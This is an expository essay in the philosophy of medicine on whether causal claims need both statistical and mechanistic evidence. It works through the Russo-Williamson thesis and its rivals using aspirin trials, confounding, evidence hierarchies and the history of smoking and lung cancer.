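# Whether Causal Claims Require Both Statistical and Mechanistic Evidence

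## The question and the concepts needed to judge it

A causal claim is a claim that one thing brings about another, for example that a drug relieves a symptom, that an exposure causes cancer, or that an instruction made an AI agent misbehave. Two kinds of evidence bear on such claims. Statistical evidence, also called difference-making evidence, is evidence that the effect is more or less frequent when the cause is present, other things being equal. Mechanistic evidence is evidence that some mechanism links the cause to the effect, or evidence of what that mechanism is. In 2007 the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued that medicine normally needs both kinds to establish a causal claim, and philosophers of medicine have disputed this ever since. The dispute also matters to agencies that license drugs or classify carcinogens, because they have to decide which studies to read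 and how much weight to give them.

### One claim, two kinds of evidence

Clinical trials support the claim that aspirin relieves migraine. *Aspirin with or without an antiemetic for acute migraine headaches in adults*, a review of medical trials by the international network Cochrane, covers thirteen studies with 4,222 participants. Within two hours, a single dose of 1,000 mg reduced moderate or severe pain to mild pain or none in 52% of the people who took it, compared with 32% of those who took a placebo. Pain disappeared altogether in 24% of the aspirin group and 11% of the placebo group. So for roughly every five people who take aspirin instead of a placebo, one more gets relief. These results show how much difference the drug makes, at what dose and how soon, and they would show this even if nobody knew what the tablet contained.

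Laboratory work on aspirin answers a different question, which is how the drug relieves pain. Aspirin irreversibly attaches an acetyl group to one particular amino acid in each of two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. *Aspirin Colorectal Cancer Prevention in Lynch Syndrome* explains that the altered enzymes can no longer turn arachidonic acid, a fatty acid, into the precursors of prostaglandins, chemical messengers involved in pain and inflammation. *Variability in the Responsiveness to Low-Dose Aspirin* credits Sune Bergström, Bengt Samuelsson and John Vane, who shared a Nobel Prize in 1982, with showing that aspirin relieves pain through this blockade.

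Nobody could use the enzyme's chemistry alone to calculate the 52% figure, or to rule out some other process in the body making up for the missing prostaglandins. But the chemistry does explain how the tablet could bring relief, which makes it harder to put the trial results down to coincidence. It also helps to predict the drug's other effects. Blood platelets depend on the same enzyme, so aspirin prolongs bleeding.

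"Aspirin relieves headache" is a generic claim, meaning that it is about kinds of thing. *Establishing causal claims in medicine* (Williamson 2019) contrasts it with the single-case claim that taking aspirin this morning relieved Bob's headache. The generic claim can be true while the claim about Bob is false. Suppose Bob had a migraine, took 1,000 mg of aspirin and felt better within two hours. In the trials, 52 in 100 people who took that dose felt better within two hours, compared with 32 in 100 who took placebo. If aspirin never prevents a recovery, about 32 of those 52 would have recovered without it. On these figures alone, the chance that Bob recovered because of the aspirin is 20 in 52, or about 38%.

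### Correlation and confounding

In everyday use, two things are correlated if they tend to go together. Williamson uses a stricter definition, under which a putative cause A and a putative effect B are correlated in a specified population if they remain probabilistically dependent after controlling for potential confounders C. In symbols, P(B | A, C) differs from P(B | not-A, C) for at least one value of C. A confounder is a third factor, such as a common cause, that can make A and B go together even though neither causes the other.

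Williamson also separates an observed correlation, which appears in the data, from a genuine one, which holds in the population that the data come from. Small samples can easily show a correlation that isn't genuine. For example, a doctor might give a useless drug to four patients and withhold it from four others, when half of all patients recover anyway. About one time in seven, the treated group will have at least two more recoveries than the untreated group by luck. With 400 patients in each group, the recovery rates would practically never differ by that much, which is 50 percentage points.

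However, a large sample does not protect against confounding. Suppose 1,000 people have headaches, half mild and half severe, and some of them drink a herbal tea that does nothing. Most people with severe headaches feel too sick to drink it. The counts below are invented.

| | Drank tea: relieved | No tea: relieved |
|---|---|---|
| Mild headache | 320 of 400 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| Severe headache | 20 of 100 (20%) | 80 of 400 (20%) |
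| Everyone | 340 of 500 (68%) | 160 of 500 (32%) |

Each row above the bottom one holds severity fixed and shows a gap of zero, so tea and relief are not correlated in Williamson's sense. The bottom row shows a gap of 36 percentage points because severity influences both who drinks tea and who recovers. An investigator who looked only at that row would credit the tea with a far larger effect than aspirin achieves for migraine.

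The investigator could do this only because somebody had recorded severity. A randomised trial doesn't need that record, because chance decides who gets the tea. Each group of 500 will contain roughly 250 mild and 250 severe cases even if nobody asks about severity, so about half of each group will recover.

In a cohort study, researchers follow a group of people over time, without assigning exposures, and compare those who have some exposure with those who do not. *Causal Pluralism in Medicine and its Implications for Clinical Practice* (Maziarz 2023) examines one such study, which asked whether older fathers are more likely to have autistic children, a question no one could settle by random assignment. Reichenberg and colleagues used data from health checks before compulsory military service, covering people born in Israel in six consecutive years of the 1980s, and concluded that the father's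 age is a risk factor. In a case-control study, researchers start with the outcome. They take people who have a disease, such as lung cancer, and people who do not, and compare how many in each group smoked. This design suits rare diseases, because a cohort would have to be very large to contain enough cases.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Medicine* points out that chance will probably leave some factors uneven between the groups in any finite randomised trial, because so many factors affect recovery. The philosopher of science John Worrall goes further, arguing that randomisation is a powerful way to stop researchers from steering particular patients towards a treatment but does nothing else.

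### Two senses of mechanism

Philosophers use "mechanism" for two different things. A complex-systems mechanism consists of parts and activities organised so that they are responsible for some phenomenon, as the heart's chambers and valves are for pumping blood. A mechanistic process is a continuous path through space and time along which something travels. Williamson's example is the electrical signal that runs down a lead from an artificial pacemaker to the heart. Most medical explanations combine the two. Aspirin, for example, travels from the stomach through the blood to the tissues, which is a process, and there it disables one part of the complex-systems mechanism that makes prostaglandins.

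A row of causes joined by arrows usually does not fully describe a mechanism, because it leaves out how the mechanism is organised. Williamson's extreme example is a chimney, which draws smoke out of a house purely through the arrangement of its bricks.

Mechanistic evidence can come from outside the laboratory. In *An Introduction to Mechanisms*, Parkkinen, Wallmann and Wilde (2018) list clinical studies, imaging, autopsy, animal experiments, computer simulation and well-confirmed theory among its sources. They also insist that a description of a mechanism is only a plausible story without evidence to support it.

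### Other explanations of a correlation

Causation is one explanation of an observed correlation between A and B. Williamson describes a dozen others, which the table condenses, with an example of each.

| Explanation | How the correlation arises | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse causation | B causes A | Early lung cancer makes people crave cigarettes |
| Confounding | The study has not adequately controlled for a third factor | Severity of headache, in the tea example |
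| Performance bias | Carers treat the two groups differently in other ways | Nurses visit patients on the new drug more often |
| Detection bias | Researchers measure B differently in the two groups | A doctor who knows who took the drug rates their pain as milder |
| Chance | The sample is too small | Four patients in each group |
| Fishing | Researchers measure so many outcomes that one is likely to match by luck | Twenty independent outcomes, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, give a 64% chance of at least one false alarm |
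| Time trends | A and B both rise over time for unrelated reasons | Coeliac disease and the spread of HIV |
| Overlapping meaning | Two terms cover some of the same cases | "Consumption" and "phthisis", both old names for tuberculosis |
| Other non-causal ties | A is part of B, or logic, mathematics or a physical law connects them | The mean and the variance of the same distribution |

An investigator who infers causation from a correlation can go wrong in two ways. The correlation may not exist in the population, for example because it arose from chance or fishing. Or it may be genuine but not causal, because the two variables share a common cause that nobody had reason to suspect or because they overlap in meaning. Williamson's case for requiring a mechanism starts from this second possibility, which remains however confident the investigator is in the correlation.

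Good study design addresses much of the list. Parkkinen and colleagues note that randomisation and statistical adjustment make confounding less likely, that blinding (not telling patients and assessors who got which treatment) reduces bias in treatment and measurement, and that larger trials reduce the role of chance.

Where a trial is impossible, investigators have to eliminate rival explanations one at a time. Nobody could ethically have assigned people to smoke for decades. During the 1950s controversy over smoking, the statistician Ronald Fisher proposed the craving hypothesis in the table, and also suggested that shared genes lead people both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. If the cancer caused the craving, giving up cigarettes should offer no protection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects the craving hypothesis on the grounds that quitting does protect people. This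 is difference-making evidence, and it counts against the hypothesis without any account of how smoke damages a lung.

### What it takes to establish a claim

For Williamson, a claim is established when it meets the standards for use as evidence in judging further claims. This requires high confidence both that the claim is true and that later evidence will not call it into question. Wilde (2025), in *Evidential Pluralism and accounts of establishing*, discusses these requirements as "threshold" and "stability". A small trial with a striking result might make a claim look very probable, even though a larger trial could easily call it into question.

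Williamson is inclined to think that people can establish false claims. It sounds natural to say that researchers had established that stress is the principal cause of stomach ulcers, and that further work showed it is not. Wilde sets out a rival account on which establishing a claim amounts to knowing it, so nobody can establish a false claim because nobody can know a falsehood. The disagreement matters more for describing past mistakes than for weighing a new study.

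Acting on a claim can require much less evidence than establishing it. Williamson allows that it may be right to start a treatment before anyone has established that it works, if the treatment has few drawbacks or if failing to treat would have serious consequences. The same applies to suspected harms. A pharmacist who sees a one in ten chance that a batch of tablets is contaminated is right to withdraw it, but she would be wrong to cite the contamination later as a known fact when a doctor asks why a patient fell ill.

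### How evidence-based medicine ranks studies

Evidence-based medicine (EBM) is a movement that grades medical evidence explicitly and usually ranks randomised trials above other studies. Its founders were reacting against reliance on expert authority. *Can Evidential Pluralism mitigate bias and motivated reasoning?* (Jones, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026) reviews their reasons. A doctor who sees a few patients recover cannot know how many would have recovered untreated, and cannot detect small effects. Reasoning from mechanisms can also mislead, because a known mechanism may look complete when undiscovered mechanisms can interfere with it.

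In its programmatic statement of 1992, the movement said that EBM "de-emphasizes intuition, unsystematic clinical experience, and pathophysiologic rationale as sufficient grounds" for clinical decisions. "Pathophysiologic rationale" means reasoning from the mechanisms of disease. The word "sufficient" matters because, according to *The need for a rationalist turn in evidence‐based medicine*, the group regarded understanding basic mechanisms as necessary for clinical practice, though not sufficient.

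Later rankings placed mechanistic evidence lower. *The Oxford 2011 Levels of Evidence* (Howick, Chalmers and colleagues, 2011) ranks the evidence on whether a treatment helps as follows.

| Level | Evidence that a treatment helps |
|---|---|
| 1 | Systematic review of randomised trials, or an n-of-1 trial (repeated measurements on a single patient) |
| 2 | Randomised trial, or observational study with a dramatic effect |
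| 3 | Non-randomised controlled cohort or follow-up study |
| 4 | Case series (patients with similar treatment, no comparison group), case-control study, or comparison with past patients |
| 5 | Mechanism-based reasoning |

A reader may move a study up a level if the effect is large, or down if the study is poor, imprecise or inconsistent with others. Howick and colleagues apply this rule only to levels 1 to 4, so mechanism-based reasoning cannot be moved up. Mechanistic evidence ranks even lower in other hierarchies. For example, Williamson reproduces a training pyramid from SUNY Downstate Medical Center that puts animal and test-tube research below opinion.

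The Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine's *Levels of Evidence* (2011) presents its ranking as a short-cut for busy people who have minutes or hours to find the likely best evidence, a more modest purpose than critics sometimes suggest. It compares the levels to five boxes opened in order. It also warns that lower-level evidence will sometimes be stronger, as when an observational study finds a dramatic effect and a review of a few trials is inconclusive. A rule about where to look first is compatible with several views about what establishes a causal claim, which is the question the parties disagree about.

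### The positions in dispute

The University of Leeds' *Is causal inference just statistical inference?* (2025) says that many researchers think associations in experimental or observational data are enough to infer causes. Jeremy Howick, a philosopher and first author of the Oxford table, argues that comparative clinical studies alone have established some treatments. Alex Broadbent, a philosopher of epidemiology, calls the discovery of mechanisms a good goal for causal inference "but a lousy method". The Russo-Williamson thesis is that establishing a causal claim normally requires establishing both a correlation and the existence of a mechanism that accounts for it. Its supporters want to extend EBM into "EBM+", which would grade mechanistic evidence alongside clinical studies. Phyllis Illari interprets the thesis as requiring evidence of two things, which a single study might supply, rather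 than two types of study. Julian Reiss rejects the thesis. Maziarz holds that observational studies, laboratory research and trials support causal claims in different senses of "cause", and that each can be enough for its own kind of clinical decision.

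## Setting the standard of proof: the Russo-Williamson thesis and its rivals

The Russo-Williamson thesis proposes a standard of proof for causal claims, and most of its rivals began as attempts to weaken or replace it. Russo and Williamson (2007), in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences*, argued that the health sciences base causal claims on evidence of both physical mechanisms and probabilistic dependence. In Williamson's later, more careful wording, establishing that A causes B in medicine normally requires establishing that A and B are correlated, in his strict sense, and that some mechanism explains cases of B by way of A and can account for the correlation.

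A mechanism "can account for" a correlation only if its effect is large enough. In the invented example of the herbal tea, tea drinkers recovered more often by 36 percentage points because their headaches were milder to begin with. If the warm liquid also soothed one patient in a hundred, a mechanism would exist, but it would explain only one of the 36 points.

To meet both requirements, investigators need only establish that a correlation and a mechanism exist, not how large the correlation is or what the mechanism consists of. Measuring the correlation and working out the mechanism are common ways to do this, but Williamson accepts other ways too.

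The thesis is about evidence and is neutral on what causation is, although Russo and Williamson used it in 2007 to argue for a particular theory of causation. Williamson intends the thesis both as a description of how medical researchers have typically established causal claims and as a norm for how they should. Broadbent (2011), in *Inferring causation in epidemiology*, objects that the description would not support the norm even if it were accurate. If doctors in the past rejected well-supported claims until somebody found a mechanism, they may have been wrong to do so.

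### Why "normally"

Williamson says "normally" because some causes are not correlated with their effects, and some have no mechanism connecting them to their effects.

A cause does not raise the probability of an effect that would have happened anyway, a situation known as overdetermination. Suppose two drugs each cure an infection in every patient, and every patient gets at least one of them. Recovery is certain either way, so taking the first drug is not correlated with recovery. An investigator could reveal the correlation by withholding the second drug. Williamson describes an unstable atom for which no such experiment is possible. The atom reaches its ground state by passing through exactly one of two intermediate states. Passing through either one causes it to reach the ground state, but the probability of reaching it is the same for both, and blocking one route would force the atom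 to take the other.

Absences pose a different problem, because an absence cannot take part in a mechanism. If failing to treat a patient causes the lack of a heartbeat, an investigator can look at the opposite case, in which treatment keeps the heart beating through an ordinary mechanism. This doesn't work if failing to treat causes a blood clot, because the opposite case, in which treatment prevents the clot, still has an absence as its effect.

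Such exceptions are not rare in medicine, since every deficiency disease is caused by an absence. Williamson thinks causation is fairly easy to establish in these cases in practice, and he leaves open how to amend the thesis to cover them.

François Claveau offers a counterexample to the Russo-Williamson thesis from economics. Economists accepted that stricter conditions for unemployment benefit reduce unemployment, although they had no measure of strictness that they could compare across countries. Ghiara (2022), in *Taking the Russo-Williamson thesis seriously in the social sciences*, suggests three replies. Studies of the mechanism, together with some randomised trials, may have established the correlation, the economists may have concluded only that an effect was likely, or the case may be one of the exceptions that the word "normally" in the thesis allows. Ghiara prefers the first reply,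 with good reason. She notes that Williamson added "normally" to allow for relations that do not exist, whereas Claveau's economists lacked evidence of a relation that probably did exist. If defenders could count every gap in the evidence as an exception, no counterexample could refute the thesis.

### The argument from the limits of statistics

One argument for the thesis starts from the many non-causal explanations of a correlation. In steps, it runs as follows.

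1. Even an established correlation may come from something other than causation, such as an unsuspected common cause.
2. So establishing a correlation is not enough to establish causation.
3. If A does cause B, some mechanism explains cases of B by way of A and accounts for the correlation.
4. So investigators also have to establish that such a mechanism exists.

Step 2 is hard to dispute, but it shows only that investigators need more than a correlation. They need a reason to exclude the other explanations, and evidence of a mechanism is one of several such reasons. Step 3 does not show that evidence of a mechanism is required, because it concerns what is true if A causes B, not what investigators must find out before they can conclude that A causes B.

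Evidence of mechanisms can be very useful for this purpose when nobody can run an experiment. Ghiara describes research by the political scientist Michael Ross on natural resources and civil war. Earlier studies had found that countries with large exports of raw materials have a higher risk of civil war. Ross pointed out that a weak rule of law might cause both, because it deters investment in manufacturing and makes war more likely. He traced the course of thirteen civil wars, looking for seven mechanisms proposed in the literature. He found five of them at work, along with four that nobody had predicted. In several countries, for example, resource wealth gave people a motive for a separatist rebellion. These findings make it hard to maintain that resources play no part in civil wars. But a weak rule of law could still account for much of the original correlation, because Ross's cases do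 not show how much of it the mechanisms explain.

Williamson agrees that comparative studies can sometimes be enough without any laboratory work. Suppose many good, independent studies agree on a large effect, investigators can rule out data fishing, time trends and non-causal relationships, and nothing else they know is evidence against a mechanism. Then the only explanations left are causation and reverse causation, and either would involve a mechanism. If the timing rules out reverse causation, only causation remains. Williamson thinks this case fits the thesis because the studies establish both the correlation and the existence of a mechanism.

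A critic can object, however, that the investigator infers the mechanism only after excluding the rival explanations. By then she can already conclude that A causes B, so the mechanism adds nothing to her case. Williamson's best reply is that investigators are rarely in this position. He finds such inferences very hard to find in the evaluations of the International Agency for Research on Cancer, which classifies carcinogens, and offers mists from strong inorganic acids as one possible example. If he is right, the thesis is good practical advice, because statistical studies seldom exclude every rival explanation on their own.

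Claveau makes much the same observation but reaches the opposite conclusion. He argues that social scientists look for mechanisms only because their statistical studies are rarely good enough, and that the best difference-making evidence would need no supplement. Ghiara replies with a different argument for the thesis, that many social scientists want a mechanism for its own sake because they do not regard a bare correlation as an explanation.

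Writing for the University of Leeds in December 2025, Williamson connected the statistical argument to the replication crisis, the discovery that many published findings do not recur when other researchers repeat the study. He partly blames the crisis on the view that causal inference is purely statistical. He considers it a normal part of science that associations often fail to recur, but thinks it does harm when researchers have already treated the association as establishing a cause. Requiring a mechanism, he argues, would make them more cautious.

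Requiring mechanistic evidence as well would probably help with the replication crisis, but so would waiting for more studies. Many associations that disappear when a study is repeated were never genuine correlations, so by Williamson's own definitions nobody should have considered even the correlation established. Broadbent notes that epidemiologists already hesitate to infer a cause from a single study and treat replication as a guiding principle. The replication crisis is therefore a good reason for a higher standard of proof, but not clearly a reason to require mechanistic evidence.

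### The argument from explanation

The other main argument concerns what people use causal claims for.

1. Doctors use causal claims to predict and to intervene, which works only if the cause makes a difference to the effect.
2. They also use causal claims to explain, for instance when they attribute a patient's lung cancer to smoking, and a medical explanation has to point to a mechanism that really exists.
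3. So a causal claim implies that there is a correlation and that there is a mechanism.
4. Nobody has established a claim without also establishing what it implies.
5. So nobody has established a causal claim without establishing both a correlation and a mechanism.

Broadbent accepts the part about mechanisms in step 3. He interprets "smoking causes lung cancer" as the claim that some mechanism, known or unknown, is responsible for the association. He denies that investigators must therefore find the mechanism first. People often know that something exists without knowing what it is, just as he knows that something is holding up his floor. The Turks knew for centuries that water turns the spirit raki cloudy, though nobody could yet explain why.

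Broadbent also argues that a general demand to identify mechanisms would make causal knowledge impossible. A mechanism consists of causal links, and each link would need a mechanism of its own. Investigators would either reach links with no further mechanism, which they could not accept, or continue forever. This is a good argument against requiring investigators to identify the mechanism, but the Russo-Williamson thesis requires them only to establish that one exists. Its defenders can avoid the regress if they allow investigators to establish this without tracing the mechanism's parts, most obviously through comparative studies.

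Even if every step is correct, the conclusion does not specify what investigators should do first. Step 5 holds whether they discover the mechanism and then accept the causal claim, or establish the causal claim in some other way and infer that a mechanism must exist.

Step 2 is also open to doubt. Smoking seems to explain a patient's lung cancer even when the doctor cannot say how smoke damages cells. Broadbent calls it a fallacy to reject an explanation merely because nobody has yet explained the explanation itself.

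### Smoking and lung cancer

The claim that smoking causes lung cancer is the best-known counterexample to the thesis. The *Annual report of the Medical Officer of Health for the year 1962* reported 199,788 lung cancer deaths in Great Britain over the previous nine years, with an average increase of more than 1,000 a year.

By then the statistical evidence was more than a decade old. In 1950 the epidemiologists Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill had published studies that they believed proved the link with smoking. The Royal College of Physicians' *Forty Fatal Years* (2002) describes the response. The committee that advised the Minister of Health on cancer was unconvinced. At a press conference in February 1954 the minister, Iain Macleod, stressed that the case rested on statistics alone, and he chain-smoked throughout. In 1960 a medical officer at the ministry wrote that "perhaps a majority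 of doctors" still did not believe the case against tobacco.

Two years later, the Royal College of Physicians' *Smoking and health* (1962) reviewed the evidence. The statistical evidence came from two kinds of survey. In the first, researchers in several countries compared lung cancer patients with other patients of the same age and sex, and every comparison found more smokers, and more heavy smokers, among those with lung cancer. In the second, researchers recorded the smoking habits of large numbers of men and then tracked their deaths by cause. Deaths from lung cancer rose steeply with the number of cigarettes smoked, and heavy smokers might have thirty times the death rate of non-smokers. Cigarette smokers fared much worse than pipe or cigar smokers. Men who had given up smoking before the surveys began had lower death rates than those who continued.

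The report also gave the risk of dying from any cause, calculated from death rates among British doctors.

| | Heavy cigarette smoker | Non-smoker |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a man of 35 dies within ten years | 1 in 23 | 1 in 90 |
| Chance that he dies before 65 | 33% | 15% |

The Royal College of Physicians warned that smoking did not account for the whole of this difference.

The evidence about mechanisms was much thinner. Tobacco smoke contained minute amounts of several substances that can produce cancer, along with irritants that affect the bronchial tubes. Smokers without cancer more often had signs of chronic lung irritation of a kind that "might precede cancer". But no one had yet given an animal lung cancer by exposing it to cigarette smoke, and the evidence on the effects of inhaling conflicted.

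The report considered eight rival explanations. Two, close to Fisher's, were that the cancer causes the craving for cigarettes and that shared genes cause both. Smoking might only determine where a cancer appears in people who would have got one anyway. Lung cancer might strike people who would once have died of tuberculosis. Smokers might be more prone to illness in general. Alcohol, car exhausts or general air pollution might be to blame. The report concluded that the obvious explanation, that smoking causes the disease, accounted for the evidence better than any of these.

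Investigators can test several of these explanations without knowing any lung biology. If smoking affected only where a cancer appeared, smokers would get no more cancer overall than other people. If smokers were sicklier by nature, it would be odd for cigarette smokers to fare so much worse than pipe smokers.

The idea of an inherited susceptibility runs into a problem of arithmetic, which the American statistician Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues pointed out in 1959. Suppose that smoking is harmless and that a gene causes the cancer. Carriers of the gene die of lung cancer at a rate r, and everyone else at a lower rate s. Let p be the share of heavy smokers who carry the gene and q the share of non-smokers who do. The death rate of heavy smokers, divided by that of non-smokers, is then

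[pr + (1 − p)s] / [qr + (1 − q)s].

For given p and q, this ratio is largest when s is zero, when it equals p/q. To produce a thirtyfold difference, the gene would have to be at least thirty times as common among heavy smokers as among non-smokers. Even if every heavy smoker carried it, at most one non-smoker in thirty could. Nobody knew of a gene with nearly as strong an influence on whether people smoke. The calculation shows, from the size of the correlation alone, how extreme a common cause would have to be, though it does not rule one out.

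In 1976, Doll and the epidemiologist Richard Peto reported on twenty years of observations of male British doctors and claimed to have established that smoking causes lung cancer. The philosopher Donald Gillies argues that they were right to claim this, even though the mechanism was still only plausible. In a 1981 report for the US government, Doll and Peto argued that careful epidemiology could identify many environmental causes of cancer. Broadbent calls this approach the "black box stance" because its followers infer causes without worrying about what happens inside the body.

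### What the case proves

Broadbent mentions smoking only briefly, as the best-known case in which waiting for a mechanism can seriously harm public health. He argues the point at greater length from childbed fever and cholera. John Snow traced cholera to the water supply in the nineteenth century. Modern epidemiologists admire his evidence but think he was wrong about how the disease spreads, so his proposed mechanism cannot be part of their reason for accepting his conclusion.

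Defenders of the thesis can reply that nobody had established the causal claim about smoking by 1962, because a shared genetic cause was still possible, and that the report's recommendations, such as higher taxes and limits on advertising, could have been sensible precautions. This reading fits the recommendations, but it fits the report's conclusions less well. The report stated without qualification that cigarette smoking is a cause of lung cancer, and it predicted that deaths would fall steeply if people stopped. It therefore used the causal claim as evidence for a further claim, which is what Williamson means by treating a claim as established. A defender would have to say that the report was wrong to do this, and Cornfield's arithmetic makes that hard to argue.

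The more promising reply is that the evidence available in 1962 had already established that a mechanism existed. On Williamson's account, comparative studies can establish this by ruling out other explanations of the correlation, and investigators had also found carcinogens in the smoke and changes in smokers' lungs. But the laboratory evidence alone did not settle whether there was a mechanism, so this reply depends mostly on the surveys. It preserves the thesis but grants Doll and Peto what they wanted, which was permission to infer a cause from good epidemiology before anyone had worked out the biology.

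### Weaker standards

Gillies prefers a weaker requirement: investigators have to establish the correlation, but the mechanism only has to be plausible. Because it is easy to invent a mechanism for almost anything, he requires general background knowledge to support it, even if nobody has tested it directly. Smoking meets this condition because smokers draw many chemicals into their lungs, and experiments had already shown that some chemicals cause cancer.

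One weakness of Gillies's standard is that background knowledge can be wrong. Broadbent recalls that doctors were sceptical when researchers proposed that a bacterium causes many stomach ulcers, because they thought bacteria could not survive in stomach acid. By Gillies's standard, the mechanism was implausible at the time, so even an excellent correlation would not have established the claim until that belief changed.

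Gillies's proposal also conflicts with the argument from explanation. According to that argument, a causal claim implies that a mechanism exists, and whoever establishes a claim establishes what it implies. If so, investigators cannot establish that smoking causes lung cancer while the existence of a mechanism remains merely plausible. Gillies's supporters could deny that causal claims imply mechanisms, but then it is unclear why they should require even a plausible one. Supporters of the original thesis must therefore either keep the strong requirement and deny that the smoking evidence was enough, or weaken the requirement and lose one of their two main arguments.

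A possible solution is to separate the evidence investigators need before they establish a causal claim from what they have established afterwards. A correlation and a plausible mechanism may be enough to establish the claim. Investigators have then also established that a mechanism exists, because the causal claim implies it.

People do something similar whenever they generalise, although here it can look like getting evidence from nowhere. A geologist who has examined many emeralds may come to know that all emeralds are green, and it follows that the emeralds still underground are green. The comparison works best if establishing a claim means knowing it. The proposal is consistent and makes sense of both the smoking case and the argument from explanation. But for someone judging new evidence, it works the same way as Gillies's standard, because its stronger requirement takes effect only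 after she has made up her mind.

A still weaker standard requires at least one of the two kinds of evidence. Its supporters distinguish between establishing a causal claim, which people need for prediction, and understanding it, which they need for explanation and which requires a mechanism. Few people would deny that a causal claim needs at least one kind of evidence, but this standard doesn't specify when one kind is enough.

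An imaginary case from Julian Reiss shows that a mechanism can operate in some people without changing the overall outcome in a population. Some viewers of violent television identify with aggressive characters, confuse fiction with reality, and become violent. The programmes deter other viewers from violence, and the two effects cancel out across the whole population. A researcher who has studied only the first group has good evidence of a mechanism, but she would be wrong to expect less violence overall if the programmes went off the air.

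Reiss adds that the researcher also appears to have a correlation, because an unmeasured common cause links watching and violence. He concludes that the two kinds of evidence support different claims, one about probabilities in a population and one about a process in some individuals. Ghiara replies that the researcher has not properly established a correlation, because she has not excluded the common cause. If she had excluded every confounder she could think of and was still wrong, this would show only that establishing a correlation is fallible, which defenders of the thesis accept. The reply is fair, but it shows that the thesis depends heavily on the requirement that the mechanism account for the correlation. To check that, the researcher would also have to know about the deterrent effect.

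### Can correlations be enough by themselves?

Some philosophers think that a rich enough pattern of correlations can reveal what causes what. In *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, Papineau (2025) explains how, using a survey of anxiety, weight and high blood pressure. Suppose that anxiety and weight are each correlated with blood pressure but not with each other. Papineau uses two principles to connect such facts to causes. Reichenbach's Principle is that if two quantities are correlated, one causes the other or they have a common cause, and the Faithfulness Condition is that uncorrelated quantities have no such link. He also assumes "causal sufficiency", meaning that the survey includes the common causes of the quantities it covers.

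On these assumptions, the correlation between anxiety and blood pressure cannot come from a common cause. A common cause outside these three variables would violate causal sufficiency, and weight cannot be the common cause because it is not correlated with anxiety. So either anxiety affects blood pressure or blood pressure affects anxiety. The same reasoning applies to weight and blood pressure, which leaves four possible arrangements.

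| Arrangement | Would anxiety and weight be correlated? |
|---|---|
| Blood pressure affects both anxiety and weight | Yes, through their common cause |
| Weight affects blood pressure, which affects anxiety | Yes |
| Anxiety affects blood pressure, which affects weight | Yes |
| Anxiety and weight both affect blood pressure | No |

Only the last arrangement fits the survey. The investigator has worked out the direction of causation from correlations alone, without an experiment and without knowing how anxiety raises blood pressure.

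In larger surveys, the method relies on conditional correlations, those that remain when investigators hold other quantities fixed. A quantity Z "screens off" the correlation between X and Y if X and Y become independent once Z is fixed, so that P(X and Y | Z) = P(X | Z) × P(Y | Z). If Z does not screen off the correlation, X and Y must have some causal link that does not run through Z.

The same reasoning works against the idea that lung cancer causes smoking. Suppose asbestos workers get more lung cancer than other people but do not smoke more. If lung cancer made people smoke, these workers should smoke more.

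Papineau thinks that actual correlations, together with his principles, have satisfactorily established that smoking causes lung cancer. He acknowledges that if social class influenced both anxiety and blood pressure, a survey that left out class could show exactly the same correlations when anxiety had no effect on blood pressure as when it did.

Opposing effects can also hide a cause. Birth control pills may cause blood clots directly, but they also prevent pregnancies, which cause clots too. If the pill caused as many clots as it prevented, users and non-users would have the same rate of clots, and the Faithfulness Condition would wrongly imply that the pill has no influence on them. Papineau regards exact cancellation as a freak event, but he warns that approximate cancellation can easily mislead researchers with limited samples. Partly because of such cases, he no longer holds that causation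 is just a pattern of correlations. He now holds that it consists in underlying laws, and that correlations are usually a good guide to them.

Papineau does not say how researchers should make sure they have included every common cause, and this is where he and Williamson are closest to a real disagreement. Williamson points out that evidence of mechanisms helps investigators decide which factors might be confounders and which way causation runs. A researcher who knew nothing about how lungs become diseased would have little idea what to measure. But Papineau's method only requires knowing what else can damage a lung, while the Russo-Williamson thesis requires having established a mechanism that leads from cigarette smoke to cancer.

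The table applies each standard to the evidence on smoking as it stood in 1962.

| Standard | Was the claim established in 1962? |
|---|---|
| Investigators must identify the mechanism (the demand that Broadbent criticises) | No. Nobody had traced how smoke produces a tumour. |
| Russo-Williamson thesis, if surveys cannot establish that a mechanism exists | No. The carcinogens and the changes in smokers' lungs were only suggestive. |
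| Russo-Williamson thesis, if surveys can establish this by elimination, as Williamson allows | Yes, provided that the surveys and other evidence had excluded the rival explanations. |
| Gillies's standard: a correlation and a plausible mechanism | Yes. Smoke was known to contain substances that can produce cancer. |
| A plausible mechanism beforehand, an established one afterwards | Yes, and the existence of a mechanism along with it. |
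| At least one of the two kinds of evidence | The evidence met this minimum, but the standard leaves open whether the correlation was enough. |
| Papineau's principles | Yes, if the surveys had missed no common cause of smoking and lung cancer. |

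## Sorting the evidence: whether the two kinds are really distinct

Whether the evidence on smoking in 1962 satisfied the Russo-Williamson thesis depends on whether a survey can be evidence of a mechanism. Phyllis Illari pointed out in 2011 that the thesis was ambiguous here, because people can sort evidence by the method that produced it, which separates trials and cohort studies from laboratory experiments, or by whether it is evidence of a correlation or of a mechanism. Shan and Williamson, in *Evidential Pluralism in the Social Sciences*, call this the difference between types and objects of evidence.

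Suppose a drug has been tested in fifty excellent trials but never studied in a laboratory. If the thesis requires both kinds of study, the trials cannot establish that the drug works, because there are no laboratory studies. If it requires evidence of both a correlation and a mechanism, the trials may be enough, provided that they show both. Howick criticised the thesis on the assumption that it requires both methods. Shan and Williamson reply that it requires evidence of both a correlation and a mechanism, from whatever source. They add that anyone assessing a causal claim should normally look at both kinds of study where both are available.

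Marchionni and Reijula (2018), in *What is mechanistic evidence, and why do we need it*, point out that this reply weakens one of the supporters' favourite complaints, that evidence hierarchies rank mechanistic evidence too low. Hierarchies rank methods, so if a randomised trial can supply mechanistic evidence, that evidence has no single place in a hierarchy. Yet Clarke, Gillies and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanisms and the Evidence Hierarchy*, accept Illari's distinction and still object that hierarchies put evidence of mechanisms at the bottom. A narrower complaint would still hold, that some hierarchies put laboratory experiments at the bottom even though much of what doctors know about how drugs work comes from such experiments.

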